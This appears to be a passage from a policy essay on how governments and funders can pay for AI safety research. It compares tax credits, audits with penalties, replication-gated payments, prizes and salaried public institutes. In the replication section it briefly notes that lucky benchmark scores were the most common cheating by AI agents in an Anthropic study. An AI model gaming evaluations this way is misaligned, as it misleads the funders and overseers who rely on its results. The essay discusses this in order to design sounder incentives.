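Outside audits work best for checking spending. The InnoCom threshold that Chen, Liu and colleagues studied looks like bad policy, because a firm gets a huge reward for the yuan of research that takes it over the threshold and nothing for the next one. In their simulations, an ordinary tax credit does better when relabelling is difficult. A threshold can do better when relabelling is easy, because InnoCom made firms apply and pass a special audit, whereas a credit open to every firm leaves auditors less time for each. Since there are only a few large AI developers to inspect, a government could use a credit and still audit each one closely.

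Audits also need a penalty to deter relabelling. Under a 25% credit, a developer gains 25 cents for each dollar of other spending it relabels as safety research. If auditors catch one dollar in five and the developer only has to repay the credit, relabelling is still profitable. To make it unprofitable, a fine on top of repayment has to exceed $1 for each relabelled dollar caught, or 25 cents if auditors catch half.

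New technical methods could make audits more reliable. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for producing audit results that others can verify, including ways to confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. They say methods for verifying the use of computing hardware are still at an early stage. Even a perfect audit of this kind could confirm that an experiment took place but couldn't show whether it was worth doing.

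A funder could check results by withholding part of its payment until the developer has published the work and an independent team has reproduced it. Suppose one in five proposed safety methods works, and a test passes 90% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't. About 69% of the methods that pass would then work. If the funder pays only for methods that also pass a second, independent test, the figure rises to 95%. A second test would also catch most lucky scores, the most common form of cheating among Anthropic's agents. But it adds little if both teams use the same flawed benchmark, and some results are too dangerous to publish in full.

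Replication doesn't separate safety from capability either, but a funder can do so by comparing the same model with and without the new method and checking its capability both times. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon rules requiring such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, so the funder should write the comparison into the contract.

A prize suits a problem that the sponsor can define in advance, such as making a given model resist a certain class of attacks without becoming less useful. The sponsor doesn't have to classify anyone's spending, but it does have to design a good test. Anthropic's study suggests that such a test should include several different benchmarks, a hidden one and a check on capability. The sponsor should also rerun the winning entry on fresh questions, because with 150 entries the winner may have been lucky. Of the remedies, prizes are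 the most vulnerable to the problem of unmeasured tasks. They will probably also become less necessary for well-defined failures if automated researchers can work on those failures for a few dollars an hour.

A public research institute can pay salaries that don't depend on a score, the kind of contract Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when important work is hard to measure. Its researchers have no tax credit to claim, so they have no reason to relabel other work as safety research, and the institute can forbid them to do capability research. But a fixed salary is the same for poor work as for good work, and if the institute finds nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether the problem was hard or the staff were idle.

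Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first worker don't distract the second. A government could offer prizes for work on known failures and employ salaried researchers to look for unknown ones. When those researchers found a new failure, they could build a test for it, and the government could offer the next prize for work on that failure.
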